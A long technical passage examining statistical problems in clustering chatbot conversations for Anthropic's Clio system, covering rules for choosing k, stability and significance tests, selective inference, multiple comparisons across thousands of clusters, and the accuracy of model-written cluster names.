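Anthropic withholds its exact values of k so that abusers can't work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. This is a real concern, because anyone who knew k and the total traffic could use the share Mk/N to estimate how large a campaign has to be before it dominates a cluster of average size.

Outsiders can't reliably compare reports without knowing how many clusters each one used. If one report puts fake reviews at 0.4% of use and the next lists a fake-review cluster at 0.1%, readers can't tell whether the behaviour became rarer or the company used four times as many clusters. If a report mentions no cluster for some behaviour, they can't tell whether the behaviour was absent or too rare for the run to show. People outside Anthropic also can't tell from the paper whether real runs use the ratio in the cost estimate.

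The case for keeping k secret seems strong for safety runs. It is weaker for published research, where the conversations are often months old and the purpose is to inform the public, although publishing k would still reveal something about the safety runs if they use a similar ratio of conversations to clusters. Anthropic could avoid most of this conflict by reporting whether each main finding holds when it halves and doubles k, without publishing k itself. An outside evaluator could also work under a confidentiality agreement and measure how large a planted campaign has to be before analysts notice it.

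### Rules that look for the right k

Statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing the number of clusters, k, from the data. These rules estimate how many groups exist, so they don't address how small a pattern a safety team needs to see. They also give conflicting answers when the data form a continuum, as with points spread evenly from 0 to 1, which have no groups.

The elbow rule chooses the number of clusters, k, from a plot of SSEₖ against k, where SSEₖ is the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres. Extra centres can always reduce SSEₖ, so the analyst picks the point where the curve bends, assuming that separating two real groups reduces SSEₖ much more than cutting one group in half. On the even interval, SSEₖ is proportional to 1/k². It falls to 25% of its k = 1 value at k = 2, then to 11%, 6% and 4% at k = 3, 4 and 5, so the plot visibly bends around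 k = 2 or 3.

*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) compares these curves for three well-separated groups, evenly spread points and a single bell-shaped cloud, and they look much alike. The bend can also move when the analyst rescales an axis or plots more values of k. Thorndike, whom Schubert credits with the method, already doubted in 1953 that the curves gave much support for choosing a number of clusters.

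One of the alternatives Schubert recommends is the variance ratio criterion, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation within them:

$$\mathrm{VRC}_k=\frac{(\mathrm{SSE}_1-\mathrm{SSE}_k)/(k-1)}{\mathrm{SSE}_k/(n-k)}$$

The analyst picks the k with the highest value. On the even interval, the value is about n(k + 1) as long as clusters hold many points. It rises with every extra cluster, so the analyst picks the largest k they try. Schubert notes that naive use of such criteria will still divide evenly spread data, although someone who looks at the whole plot may see that something is wrong.

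**The silhouette.** For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The analyst picks the k with the highest average score. This rule assumes that good clusters are compact and far apart. The score needs at least two clusters, so an analyst following this rule can never conclude that there are no groups. For the points spread evenly over an interval, the average is 0.63 for k = 2, 0.59 for k = 3 and 0.54 for k = 10, so the analyst would choose two clusters and could report a fairly respectable score.

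Scores from different kinds of data are not comparable either. In *TRACE*, the average distance is 0.57 between two summaries of the same action and 0.95 between summaries of different actions, which gives a score of only 0.40. Pairs of near-paraphrases would score worse than a line of points cut arbitrarily in half, because distances between embeddings vary so little.

**The gap statistic.** Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the real data with artificial data that has no groups, usually points spread uniformly over the same range. If SSE′ₖ is the result for the artificial data, the gap is

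$$\mathrm{Gap}_k=\mathbb{E}[\log \mathrm{SSE}'_k]-\log \mathrm{SSE}_k$$

The analyst takes the smallest k whose gap is at least Gapₖ₊₁ − sₖ₊₁, where s allows for random variation in the artificial data. Unlike the silhouette, this rule can return k = 1. On the even interval, the real and artificial data have the same distribution, so the gap should be about zero for every k and the rule should usually return 1. But Schubert found that the rule did not identify his uniform data as having no groups.

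A more serious problem is that a continuum need not be uniform. Suppose the points are spread evenly around a circle, and the artificial points fill the square that contains it. Doubling a large k cuts the squared distance to about a quarter on the circle but only to about half in the square. The gap therefore rises by about log 2, or 0.69, with each doubling, so more clusters always look better. This happens even though the circle has no groups, because it is a thin curve in a wider space. Conversation embeddings might well form a similar shape in many more dimensions.

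**Prediction strength.** This rule tests whether one half of the data predicts the clusters of the other half. The analyst clusters a training half and a test half separately, then assigns the test points to the training half's centres. For a test cluster Aⱼ with nⱼ points, the score is the share of its pairs that the training centres also keep together, and the prediction strength is the lowest such share:

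$$\mathrm{ps}(k)=\min_{j}\frac{\text{pairs in }A_j\text{ that stay together}}{n_j(n_j-1)/2}$$

R Documentation's *Prediction strength for estimating number of clusters*, a help page for statistical software, gives the usual advice to take the largest k with a prediction strength above 0.8 or 0.9. This assumes that clusters which reappear in new data are real. But in large samples, for any fixed k, k-means finds nearly the same clusters again even when the points are spread evenly over an interval and have no real clusters. With two halves of 10,000 such points and k = 2, the prediction strength is about 0.99, and with enough data every k the analyst tries would pass. For a run with thousands of clusters, the rule is too strict, because a single unstable cluster is enough to fail the whole partition.

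An analyst could therefore cite an established rule to justify dividing the same evenly spread points into one cluster, two, three or as many as the software allows.

Data with real groups can also have more than one sensible k. Schubert generated data with 25 groups, some of which overlapped. By his own measure, the biggest improvement came at k = 8 and the finest useful division at k = 25. Several distance-based scores were best at k = 21, which merged groups that touched. He concludes that cluster analysis has no optimal solution and that the interesting result depends on the user.

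The problem is worse at Clio's scale. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, points out that when a task is likely to produce many clusters, users can't say in advance how many they want, and neither more nor fewer is always better. He knew of no satisfactory objective for such tasks. Von Luxburg's general explanation for why rules for choosing k disappoint is that each one needs an implicit definition of a cluster to score anything.

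### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Several researchers have asked whether a better definition would settle the matter. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between items and return one partition. He proved that no method can satisfy these three conditions together:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
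- **Richness:** every possible partition is the output for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart, the partition stays the same.

Four requests, two about spreadsheets (1 and 2) and two about emails (3 and 4), are enough to show the conflict. Richness means that some set of distances puts all four in one cluster, and consistency means that they stay in one cluster if the distances shrink. The method therefore returns one cluster whenever all distances are at most some threshold, say 1. By the same reasoning, it returns {1, 2} and {3, 4} whenever the distances within those pairs are small enough, say at most 1, and the distances between them are large enough, say at least 10.

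If the requests in each pair are now 0.01 apart and the two pairs are 1 apart, all distances are at most 1, so the method returns one cluster. Multiplying every distance by 10 gives 0.1 and 10, and the method then returns two clusters, although scale invariance requires the result to stay the same.

K-means with a preset k does not satisfy richness, since it can return only partitions into k clusters. For Clio, a person has chosen the number of clusters, a choice that, by the theorem, no method can make while meeting all of the theorem's conditions.

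Many researchers think consistency is the condition to drop or weaken. Ackerman and Ben-David's *Measures of Clustering Quality* gives an example in which the points of six good clusters move in the way the condition allows, until they form three obvious groups. Three clusters now describe the data better, even though the six are no worse than before, but a consistent method would have to keep returning six. The paper therefore replaces the method with a score for partitions and requires only that such a change never makes a partition's score worse, which still lets another partition overtake it. All three conditions can hold together in this version. One score that satisfies them divides each point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, then averages the ratios.

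Another way to avoid the conflict is to build a tree of clusters, which can contain both the large cluster and the two smaller ones inside it. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, prove that infinitely many tree-building methods satisfy versions of all three conditions. The trees these methods produce can differ greatly, but all of them include any groups that are sufficiently well separated. The result gives no guarantee for Clio's tree, which a language model builds on top of k-means clusters. If conversations form a continuum, there may also be few well-separated groups for the trees to have in common.

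*Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) keeps Kleinberg's three conditions but applies them only to data with clear gaps between groups. A version of k-means can then satisfy all three. By the paper's own account, the gaps must be very large, so the result is a poor match for conversations.

Ben-David describes a conflict between keeping similar items together and keeping dissimilar items apart. If items lie along a line, each close to the next, and close neighbours must share a cluster, then all the items end up in one cluster, including the very different ones at the two ends. Allowing only similar items in each cluster means separating some close neighbours. No calculation can settle which requirement matters more, because that depends on what the clusters are for.

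von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, in *Clustering*, likewise argue that people should judge a clustering by its end use. Ben-David gives some examples. When a hospital merges duplicate patient records, it must avoid putting two people in one cluster. Someone predicting how a fungus will spread must keep neighbouring plants together, however long the chain becomes. School districts need to be of similar size.

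Searching for coordinated abuse is like the patient records case. Mixing unrelated chats into a cluster hides the campaign, so a safety team should accept many small clusters, including several for the same topic. The team could choose k based on the smallest campaign it wants to see. For a campaign of M chats to make up half of an average cluster, k has to be about N/(2M), which is 100,000 in the example above. A report on how people use a chatbot needs a smaller number of clusters that readers can understand. Choosing k by purpose removes the contradiction, but it also means that neither value of k is the true number of kinds of conversation.

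### HDBSCAN and its minimum size

HDBSCAN does not ask the analyst for k. It looks for dense regions with sparser space around them. It first measures how crowded each point's surroundings are by taking the distance to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour, which is called the core distance. It then replaces the distance between two points with

$$d_{\mathrm{reach}}(a,b)=\max\{\mathrm{core}(a),\ \mathrm{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

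This pushes isolated points farther from all the others, so that a few stray conversations can't join two dense groups together. The algorithm links the points into a tree using these distances, then cuts the links from longest to shortest, which breaks the data into smaller, denser pieces.

When a cluster breaks in two, the algorithm treats the pieces as new clusters if both meet the minimum cluster size. If one is smaller, its points drop out and the rest continues as the same cluster. At the end, the standard version keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities and labels all other points as noise.

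The minimum cluster size limits how small a pattern the clustering can show, much as k does. With a minimum of 10, the five campaign chats in the sample of one million cannot form their own cluster, however similar they are. Since the sample is 1% of traffic, a minimum of 10 corresponds to about 1,000 chats in the full traffic. Lowering the minimum to 5 makes the campaign detectable in principle, but only about 56% of samples would contain five or more of its chats. A lower minimum also allows more accidental clusters, because even evenly spread data has random dense spots, and more of them can be large enough to count.

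HDBSCAN still has an advantage over k-means for finding rare campaigns. It has no fixed number of centres for large topics to use up, so a tight group can form its own cluster. It can also leave ordinary conversations unassigned instead of adding them to the nearest cluster and diluting it. But density is hard to estimate when hundreds of dimensions make nearly all distances similar, so analysts often run UMAP first, even though it can create gaps that aren't in the original data. Tamkin and colleagues tried HDBSCAN for building Clio's hierarchy and found the results worse than Claude's.

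The noise can also make up a large part of the data, as it did in the older system that *RAILS* describes. A campaign smaller than the minimum cluster size may end up in the noise, so a safety team that uses HDBSCAN should also read some of the unassigned conversations.

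## Testing whether a group is really there

After choosing the number of clusters, k, an analyst still can't tell which clusters are real groups and which are slices of a continuum. One way to check is to run the same analysis on a null model (artificial data without groups), as the gap statistic does. If the results on the artificial data look just as good, the original clusters are not evidence of groups.

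### Stability compared with data that has no groups

Because instability tends to rise with k whatever the data, a raw score means little. The overview by von Luxburg describes a correction called normalised stability. For a given k, it takes three steps:

1. Measure the instability of the real data, using random subsets.
2. Make artificial datasets of the same size without groups, and measure their instability in the same way.
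3. Divide the first result by the second.

$$\mathrm{Instab}_{\text{norm}}(k)=\frac{\mathrm{Instab}_{\text{real}}(k)}{\mathrm{Instab}_{\text{null}}(k)}$$

If clusterings of the real conversations disagree on 2% of pairs and clusterings of the artificial data, which has no groups, disagree on 8%, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means clusterings of the real data are no more stable than clusterings of data without groups.

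The same comparison can serve as a significance test. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null model were true. If the real data is more stable than all 99 artificial datasets, the p-value is 0.01.

Some researchers instead shuffle the cluster labels among the real points and divide the clustering's instability by that of the shuffled labels. This corrects only for chance agreement, so points spread evenly over an interval would easily pass the test.

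In von Luxburg's experience, normalising often made no difference to the result, though she had not studied this thoroughly.

### What scrambling destroys

The artificial data can be uniform, as it usually is for the gap statistic. Von Luxburg considers it more practical to shuffle each coordinate of the real data separately, so that an artificial embedding takes its first number from one conversation, its second from another, and so on.

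Scrambling removes groups, but it also removes every correlation between coordinates. For example, points spaced evenly along the diagonal of a square form no groups, but scrambling their coordinates still spreads them across the whole square.

With k = 2, the diagonal has one best cut, at its midpoint, so clusterings of different large samples agree almost perfectly. The filled square has two equally good cuts, one separating left from right and the other top from bottom. Two independent samples give different cuts half the time, and the two cuts disagree on half of all pairs of points, so the instability stays near 0.25 however large the samples are. The normalised score for the diagonal is therefore close to zero, which looks like strong evidence for two groups.

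The coordinates of text embeddings are correlated too, so a collection of conversations could look far more clustered than its scrambled copy even if the conversations varied continuously, with no separate groups. A fairer null model has to keep the correlations.

### SigClust and the dip test

SigClust, a test that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, does this. Its null hypothesis is that all the data comes from a single normal distribution, which may be stretched in any direction. The alternative is simply that it doesn't. The test statistic, as *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) sets it out, is the variation left after k-means makes two clusters, divided by the total variation:

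$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{\sum_i \min_{j=1,2}\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

The analyst fits a normal distribution to the data, simulates many datasets from it and clusters each one. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose index is no larger than that of the real data.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that a single normal distribution describes the data poorly. In one dimension, the index is about 0.36 for a normal distribution of any width and 0.25 for evenly spread points. SigClust would therefore usually reject the null hypothesis for a sample of just 100 evenly spread points, although they have no groups. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) acknowledges that uniform data may not count as a single cluster in SigClust's sense.

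This matters when testing two neighbouring clusters from a large run. If k-means has cut them out of a continuum, together they may form a roughly evenly filled block with sharp edges, and SigClust could reject that block as a single cluster because of its shape.

SigClust can also miss a small group that really is separate. Suppose 99% of points follow a normal distribution on a line and 1% lie together six standard deviations from its centre. With k = 2, k-means cuts the main group in half instead of isolating the small one. The index is then about 0.46, higher than for a single normal distribution, so the result is not significant. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows another case where standard SigClust can't confirm a division between outliers and the rest.

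Testing is also harder in high dimensions. The covariance matrix of a 768-dimensional embedding, which records how the coordinates vary together, has 295,296 separate entries. SigClust avoids estimating most of them by rotating the data so that only the variance along each main direction matters. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) covers how to estimate those variances from few data points.

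Other tests use a null model with a single peak of any shape. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) does this because SigClust is unsuited to data that isn't normal. The dip test is the simplest version for points on a line. Its statistic is the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and the nearest cumulative distribution with one peak. A flat plateau counts as one peak, so evenly spread points normally pass as a single group. Rejecting the null is evidence of at least two dense regions with a sparser one between them, which is much closer to what most people mean by groups.

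The dip test works only on one-dimensional data, so an analyst has to project the embeddings onto a line, such as the one through two cluster centres. The analyst should choose the line using half of the conversations and run the test on the other half, because a small sample in 768 dimensions will show two peaks along some line. Even two real peaks may have an unimportant cause, such as a summarising model that uses two stock phrasings for the same request.

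### Checking one cluster at a time

The tests above assess a whole dataset or a single split, but clusters in the same partition can differ widely in stability, as the library-science themes did. Hennig, a statistician, devised a check that scores each cluster separately.

The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, so that some conversations appear more than once and about 37% are missing. After clustering the new sample, the analyst looks for the best match for each original cluster, counting only members that were drawn again. The measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both clusters divided by the number in either:

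$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In the six-request example, the spreadsheet cluster was {1, 2, 3} in one run and {1, 2} in another, which gives an overlap of 2/3, or 0.67. The email cluster grew from {4, 5, 6} to {3, 4, 5, 6}, which gives 0.75. The analyst repeats this for about 100 samples and averages the overlaps for each cluster.

R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the help page for Hennig's software, suggests how to read the averages.

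| Average overlap | Suggested reading |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Possibly a pattern, but which points belong to it is very doubtful |
| Below 0.60 | Not to be trusted |

The software also counts a cluster as dissolved in any run where its overlap is 0.5 or less. *Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) gives some theoretical support for this cutoff, which is also a natural one because two separate clusters can't both overlap the same original cluster by more than half. The other thresholds are rules of thumb, and nobody derived them for partitions with thousands of clusters of text.

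With this check, a company could find that a cluster of near-identical spam requests scores 0.95 while the surrounding clusters of ordinary marketing work score 0.5. It could then rely on the spam cluster and ignore the borders between the marketing clusters.

The help page warns that a stable cluster may not be valid. For example, the two halves of an evenly filled interval would score close to 1, even though they are not separate groups. An analyst can allow for this by running the same check on artificial data generated from a null model, which has no separate groups. If clusters of similar size in that data also score 0.95, the spam cluster's score is unremarkable.

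### Testing a difference that the clustering created

A clustering algorithm separates data into clusters that differ from each other. If an analyst then compares the averages of two clusters and gets a tiny p-value, that doesn't by itself show that the groups are real.

Take 100 draws from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split them at zero. About 50 fall on each side. The averages are close to −0.80 and 0.80, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.60. The t statistic divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

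$$t=\frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/50+1/50}}\approx 13$$

Researchers usually call a t statistic above about 2 significant. A value of 13 would have a probability of far less than one in a billion if someone had formed the two groups without looking at the numbers. But all the draws come from one population, and more data only makes the mistaken finding of two groups look more convincing. With 10,000 draws, the statistic is about 132.

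The halves must have different averages because one contains all the larger numbers. The analyst is wrong to treat this difference as evidence of two populations.

The same thing happens on real data. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, split 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six clusters. The difference between every pair of clusters was extremely significant on an ordinary test, although all the images showed the same digit.

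The error is harder to spot when the analyst compares clusters on a score that wasn't used to form them. Suppose a company clusters summaries of conversations and then compares the clusters' average concern scores. The summary and the score both come from models that read the same conversation, so if a user mentions a weapon, the mention is likely to affect both. A cluster whose summaries mention weapons will therefore tend to have a higher average score, even if conversations range continuously from harmless to worrying.

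A formula from Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, gives the size of this effect for normal data. If two measurements have correlation ρ, and k-means splits n items in two using the first, the t statistic for the second is on average about

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt n}{\sqrt{\pi/2-\rho^2}}$$

With a perfect correlation and 100 items, this gives the 13 from the example. With a correlation of only 0.3, it gives 2.5 for 100 conversations and 25 for 10,000. A company with a large dataset could therefore get an extremely small p-value from a weak link between summaries and scores.

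Such a comparison can still be informative. If two clusters differ in average concern, reviewers may reasonably read the more worrying one first, but the difference isn't evidence that the clusters are separate kinds of conversation.

### Why a second sample doesn't help

The usual way to avoid testing an idea on the data that suggested it is to use new data. Here, an analyst would cluster half the conversations, assign the other half to the nearest cluster centres, and compare the groups using only the second half.

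In the normal-distribution example, the first 100 draws would put the boundary near zero. The analyst would then sort another 100 draws by whether they are above or below it. The group averages would again be near −0.80 and 0.80, and the t statistic near 13. This happens because the analyst uses the new values both to sort the draws and to measure the difference between the groups, even though the boundary comes from the first set.

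In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show this failure in simulated data that has no groups. They and other statisticians have developed two main alternatives.

### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues instead calculate a p-value that accounts for the clustering step. They consider only datasets that would have produced the same two clusters, and calculate how often the difference between the clusters would be at least as large as the one observed if their true averages were the same.

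To answer it, they imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line through their averages, while everything else stays fixed. At some distances the algorithm still returns the same clusters, and at others it doesn't. Let S be the set of distances at which it does, and d the distance in the real data. The p-value is

$$p=P(\varphi\ge d\mid \varphi\in S)$$

where φ follows the distribution that the distance would have if the true averages were equal and nobody had clustered the data.

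In the normal example, d is about 1.60. The draw nearest the boundary is typically about 0.0125 away, so moving the halves together by a total of 0.025 would push it across and change the clusters. S therefore starts at roughly 1.57. Almost no datasets would have a distance of at least 1.57 by chance, but about 37% of those that do have a distance of 1.60 or more. The p-value is therefore 0.37, so there is no longer evidence for two populations.

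If the two halves had a wide gap between them, the analyst could push them much closer together before the clusters changed. S would start well below d, and the p-value could be tiny.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 600 immune cells of one type, which they divided into three clusters. An ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of clusters, while their method gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed three real cell types, their method gave p-values below 10⁻²⁷.

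The method can also miss real differences. In penguin data, three pairs of clusters containing different species looked clearly separate, but their p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. The observed distances were close to the edge of S, where the test has little power.

Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means. To make the calculation feasible, they consider only datasets that give the same assignments at every step of the algorithm, not just at the end. They acknowledge that this condition reduces the test's power. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the method to test one feature at a time.

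### Data thinning

Another approach splits every item's measurements in two, instead of splitting the list of items. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, call this data thinning. For a normally distributed value x with standard deviation σ, the analyst draws random noise e with standard deviation σ/2 and makes two parts:

$$x^{(1)}=\frac{x}{2}+e,\qquad x^{(2)}=\frac{x}{2}-e$$

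The two parts add up to x, and they are statistically independent if σ is correct. The analyst clusters the items using their first parts, then compares the second parts across clusters. Every item has both parts, so the label assigned from its first part alone also applies to its second. In the normal example, the second parts would differ between clusters only by chance.

This method requires the analyst to know the true variance, σ². If the analyst assumes a different value, s², the two parts have a covariance of (σ² − s²)/4, and some of the artificial difference carries over into the test. By Hivert and colleagues' formula, an assumed variance that is 10% too low raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 7% with 100 items, but to 99% with 10,000.

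Hivert and colleagues also point out that when the data has real groups, correct thinning requires knowing the variance within each group, which the analyst can't estimate without already knowing the groups.

Researchers tested a version of thinning for count data on 454 bone-marrow cells of one kind from a single donor, using 500 genes. The cells were not expected to form groups, but the false-alarm rate was 100%. The method had split each gene's counts separately, so correlations between genes made the clusters found in the first parts appear in the second parts too. When the researchers clustered and tested one gene at a time, the rate fell to 5%.

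### Why these tests fit text embeddings badly

Both approaches have been tested mainly on cells, images and simulated numbers. Several of their assumptions are doubtful for conversations.

Selective inference for k-means and the thinning recipe above assume that the data are normally distributed. Embeddings scaled to length one lie on the surface of a sphere, so they can't be normally distributed. The selective tests also treat items as independent, but one user may send dozens of related requests.

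To run the tests, an analyst needs to know how the coordinates vary and correlate when there are no group differences. Gao and colleagues estimated this from 9,303 other cells of the same type. A company has no comparable set of conversations that it knows are all of one kind. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (October 2026) shows that statisticians are still working on the problem.

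Chen and Witten's calculation is also hard to scale, because it requires solving an inequality for each combination of item, cluster and step. With 100,000 conversations, 1,000 clusters and 50 steps, comparing one pair of clusters requires solving about five billion inequalities.

*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026), the closest work to embeddings, tests clusters formed from a neural network's internal representations. In one experiment with three clusters, an ordinary test found a difference between the first two 58 times out of 100, and the corrected test found one 24 times. The method probably won't transfer directly to a language model, because a language model's input is words, which don't vary by small amounts of normally distributed noise.

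Even a perfect test for a difference in averages would not show whether conversations fall into separate groups. Selective inference tests the null hypothesis that two clusters have the same true average and differ only by noise. If conversations range continuously from spreadsheet questions to workplace emails, the conversations at each end have different true averages, so a test with enough power should reject the null hypothesis even though no gap separates the two ends. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) similarly warns that a valid comparison of selected clusters is not automatically evidence about underlying groups. For conversations, a dip in density between two clusters would be more relevant evidence than a difference in their averages.

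### Looking for the strangest of 10,000 clusters

Safety analysts usually sort thousands of clusters by some score and look at the top of the list, rather than testing one cluster chosen in advance. Chance alone can produce alarming results at the top of such a list.

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of conversations, regardless of topic. In 10,000 clusters of 100 conversations each, the average cluster has two flagged conversations, but there is about an 85% chance that at least one cluster has nine or more. For a single cluster chosen in advance, the probability of nine or more is about 0.0002, so an analyst who forgets the other 9,999 clusters could easily report such a cluster as a discovery.

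Testing each cluster at the usual 5% level would produce up to 500 false alarms. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of tests, giving 0.000005. A cluster then needs at least 12 flagged conversations to raise an alarm. This controls false alarms, but a cluster with a true rate of 10%, five times the average, would be missed about 70% of the time.

The problem is worse when clusters are compared with each other, because 10,000 clusters form almost 50 million pairs. Selective inference doesn't solve this by itself, because Gao and colleagues' guarantee covers a pair picked at random, not the pair that looks most different. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends Chen and Witten's test to several pairs at once, which is still far fewer than 50 million.

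As with maps, a safety team that can read the conversations can afford more false alarms than a company that publishes the finding.

Splitting the sample does help with this problem. The analyst finds the most unusual cluster in one half of the data, saves all the cluster centres, and assigns each conversation in the other half to the nearest one. If the nine flagged conversations were due to chance, the cluster's flagged share in the second half should fall back to about 2%. If it stays near 9%, conversations in that region are flagged more often, whether or not the region has a natural boundary.

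## Cluster names, categories and the published accuracy figures

An analyst looking for the strangest of 10,000 clusters reads their names, each at most ten words long, and decides from the name whether a cluster deserves attention. Tamkin and colleagues published accuracy figures for the summaries, clusters and names in the 2024 version of Clio, and most of the figures were above 90%. They are good evidence that names usually fit the conversations under them, but they don't show that a second run would find the same clusters.

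### How Clio chooses a name

Clio gives its naming model 50 random summaries from inside a cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it. It prompts the model for specific names, such as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites", because they are more useful to a safety team than names like "Help with writing".

*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) describes how a model that labels one cluster at a time can produce a label that also fits several others, or is too vague to identify any of them. Clio addresses this problem by showing its naming model summaries from neighbouring clusters, but the model does not see those clusters' names, so duplicates can still occur.

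Names also vary by chance. Each run draws a different 50 summaries, and the model writes at temperature 1, which means it picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. At a temperature near 0, it would almost always pick the likeliest word. The same cluster could therefore be named "Write cover letters for job applications" in one run and "Tailor CVs to job adverts" in the next. An analyst comparing two months by name might mistake the new name for a change in what users want.

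### Names that fit only some of the conversations

Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 conversations about job applications. In 850 of them, users want honest help, and in 150 they ask Claude to invent a degree or a former employer. A sample of 50 given to the naming model would contain seven or eight of the dishonest requests on average, and almost certainly at least one. But the model's instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, and "Write and improve job applications" does that. The name leaves out the 150 requests because the model followed its instructions, so a better model wouldn't necessarily help.

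Colouring the map by average concern score might not help either. If 85% of a cluster's requests are honest and score 1, and the other 15% are dishonest and score 4, the average is 1.45, which looks harmless. Showing the share of conversations that score 4 or more would work better, since 15% is hard to overlook.

The opposite mistake is giving a mostly harmless cluster an alarming name, which can happen by chance in sampling. If 40% of a large cluster is harmful, there is about a 6% chance that more than half of the 50 sampled summaries are harmful, and the model may then name the cluster after the harmful ones.

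Clio can also give a broader category a name that fits only a minority of its conversations, because the model sees the names of the clusters in the category but not their sizes. For example, a category might contain six clusters of 60 conversations each about writing phishing emails, and four clusters of 400 each about training staff to recognise them. Because six of the ten names describe fraud, the model might call the category "Write phishing emails and scam messages". Only 18% of the category's 1,960 conversations would fit that name.

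In Clio's prompts for proposing categories and removing duplicates, clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This preference suits a safety team, which can read the conversations, but in a published chart it could make 1,600 conversations about staff training look like fraud.

### How categories lose the original request

Cluster names can become less accurate at each higher level of the hierarchy. One WildChat user asked why a crew in the online game Roblox would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio put the conversation in "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which is accurate. One level up, the conversation fell under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", and at the top level under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". The user had not asked about sports business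 or creating media.

Part of the reason is that the model must assign every cluster to exactly one category, even when several fit. One doubtful decision therefore determines the category of every conversation in the cluster. Clio shuffles the list of categories before each assignment, which stops the model from systematically favouring those near the top but doesn't make borderline cases clearer.

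The number of categories can also vary between runs, because Clio gives the model a target and allows anything from half to one and a half times that number. With a target of 100, one run could produce 60 categories and another 140, and a topic's share might halve only because the second run split it into two categories.

*Urania* places each category name in the embedding space and assigns every cluster to the nearest one, instead of relying on a language model's judgement. This method can also miscategorise clusters. In one of the paper's examples, a cluster of chemical company profiles ended up under "Broad AI Applications, Ethics, and General Knowledge".

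### What reviewers checked by hand

Anthropic staff checked each stage of Clio separately, using random conversations from Claude.ai and conversations whose last turn the company's safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful.

| Question for the reviewers | Material | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary reflect the conversation? | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
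| Does the cluster's name fit its contents? | 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Does the higher-level name fit its contents? | 183 higher-level clusters | 95% | 99% |

The 96% that Tamkin and colleagues give for summaries combines the two columns, and half of the 200 conversations were flagged. For a report on ordinary use, the 93% is more relevant. It comes from 100 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. At 93% accuracy, a run over a million conversations would produce about 70,000 inaccurate summaries. These errors occur mostly in long conversations with several topics, so they affect some kinds of use more than others. The same number of errors scattered at random would do little harm.

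The reviewers also scored the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and compared their scores with Claude's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means both put the conversations in the same order. This supports using the score to decide what to read first. It is weaker evidence that a particular conversation deserves a 3 rather than a 4, because a model that scored everything one point too high could still have a perfect rank correlation. Including so many flagged conversations probably raised the correlation, since ranking a bomb threat above a recipe is easier than ranking two recipes.

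Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, about 32 per cluster. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a request to analyse a share price in a cluster about business case studies. When names for flagged conversations were wrong, they usually described the type of harm too generally.

In this check, reviewers judge whether the conversations in a cluster fit its name, but they don't count conversations in other clusters that would fit it too. In the earlier example of 4,000 requests for fake reviews spread over forty clusters, every request could be in a cluster with a fitting name, and the reviewers would find no errors. Anyone who treated the largest of those clusters as the total would still far underestimate the number of requests.

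Broad names pass the check more easily than specific ones, because almost any conversation fits a name like "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The check also can't distinguish natural groups from slices of a continuum. For example, everyone in the polling company's 18-to-34 group would fit the group's name, even though age is a continuum.

Other studies measure accuracy in a similar way. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), people judged whether the theme a language model had assigned to a social media post matched the post. On Bluesky, about 90% of the themes matched, but the researchers had first removed clusters whose summaries didn't fit their texts.

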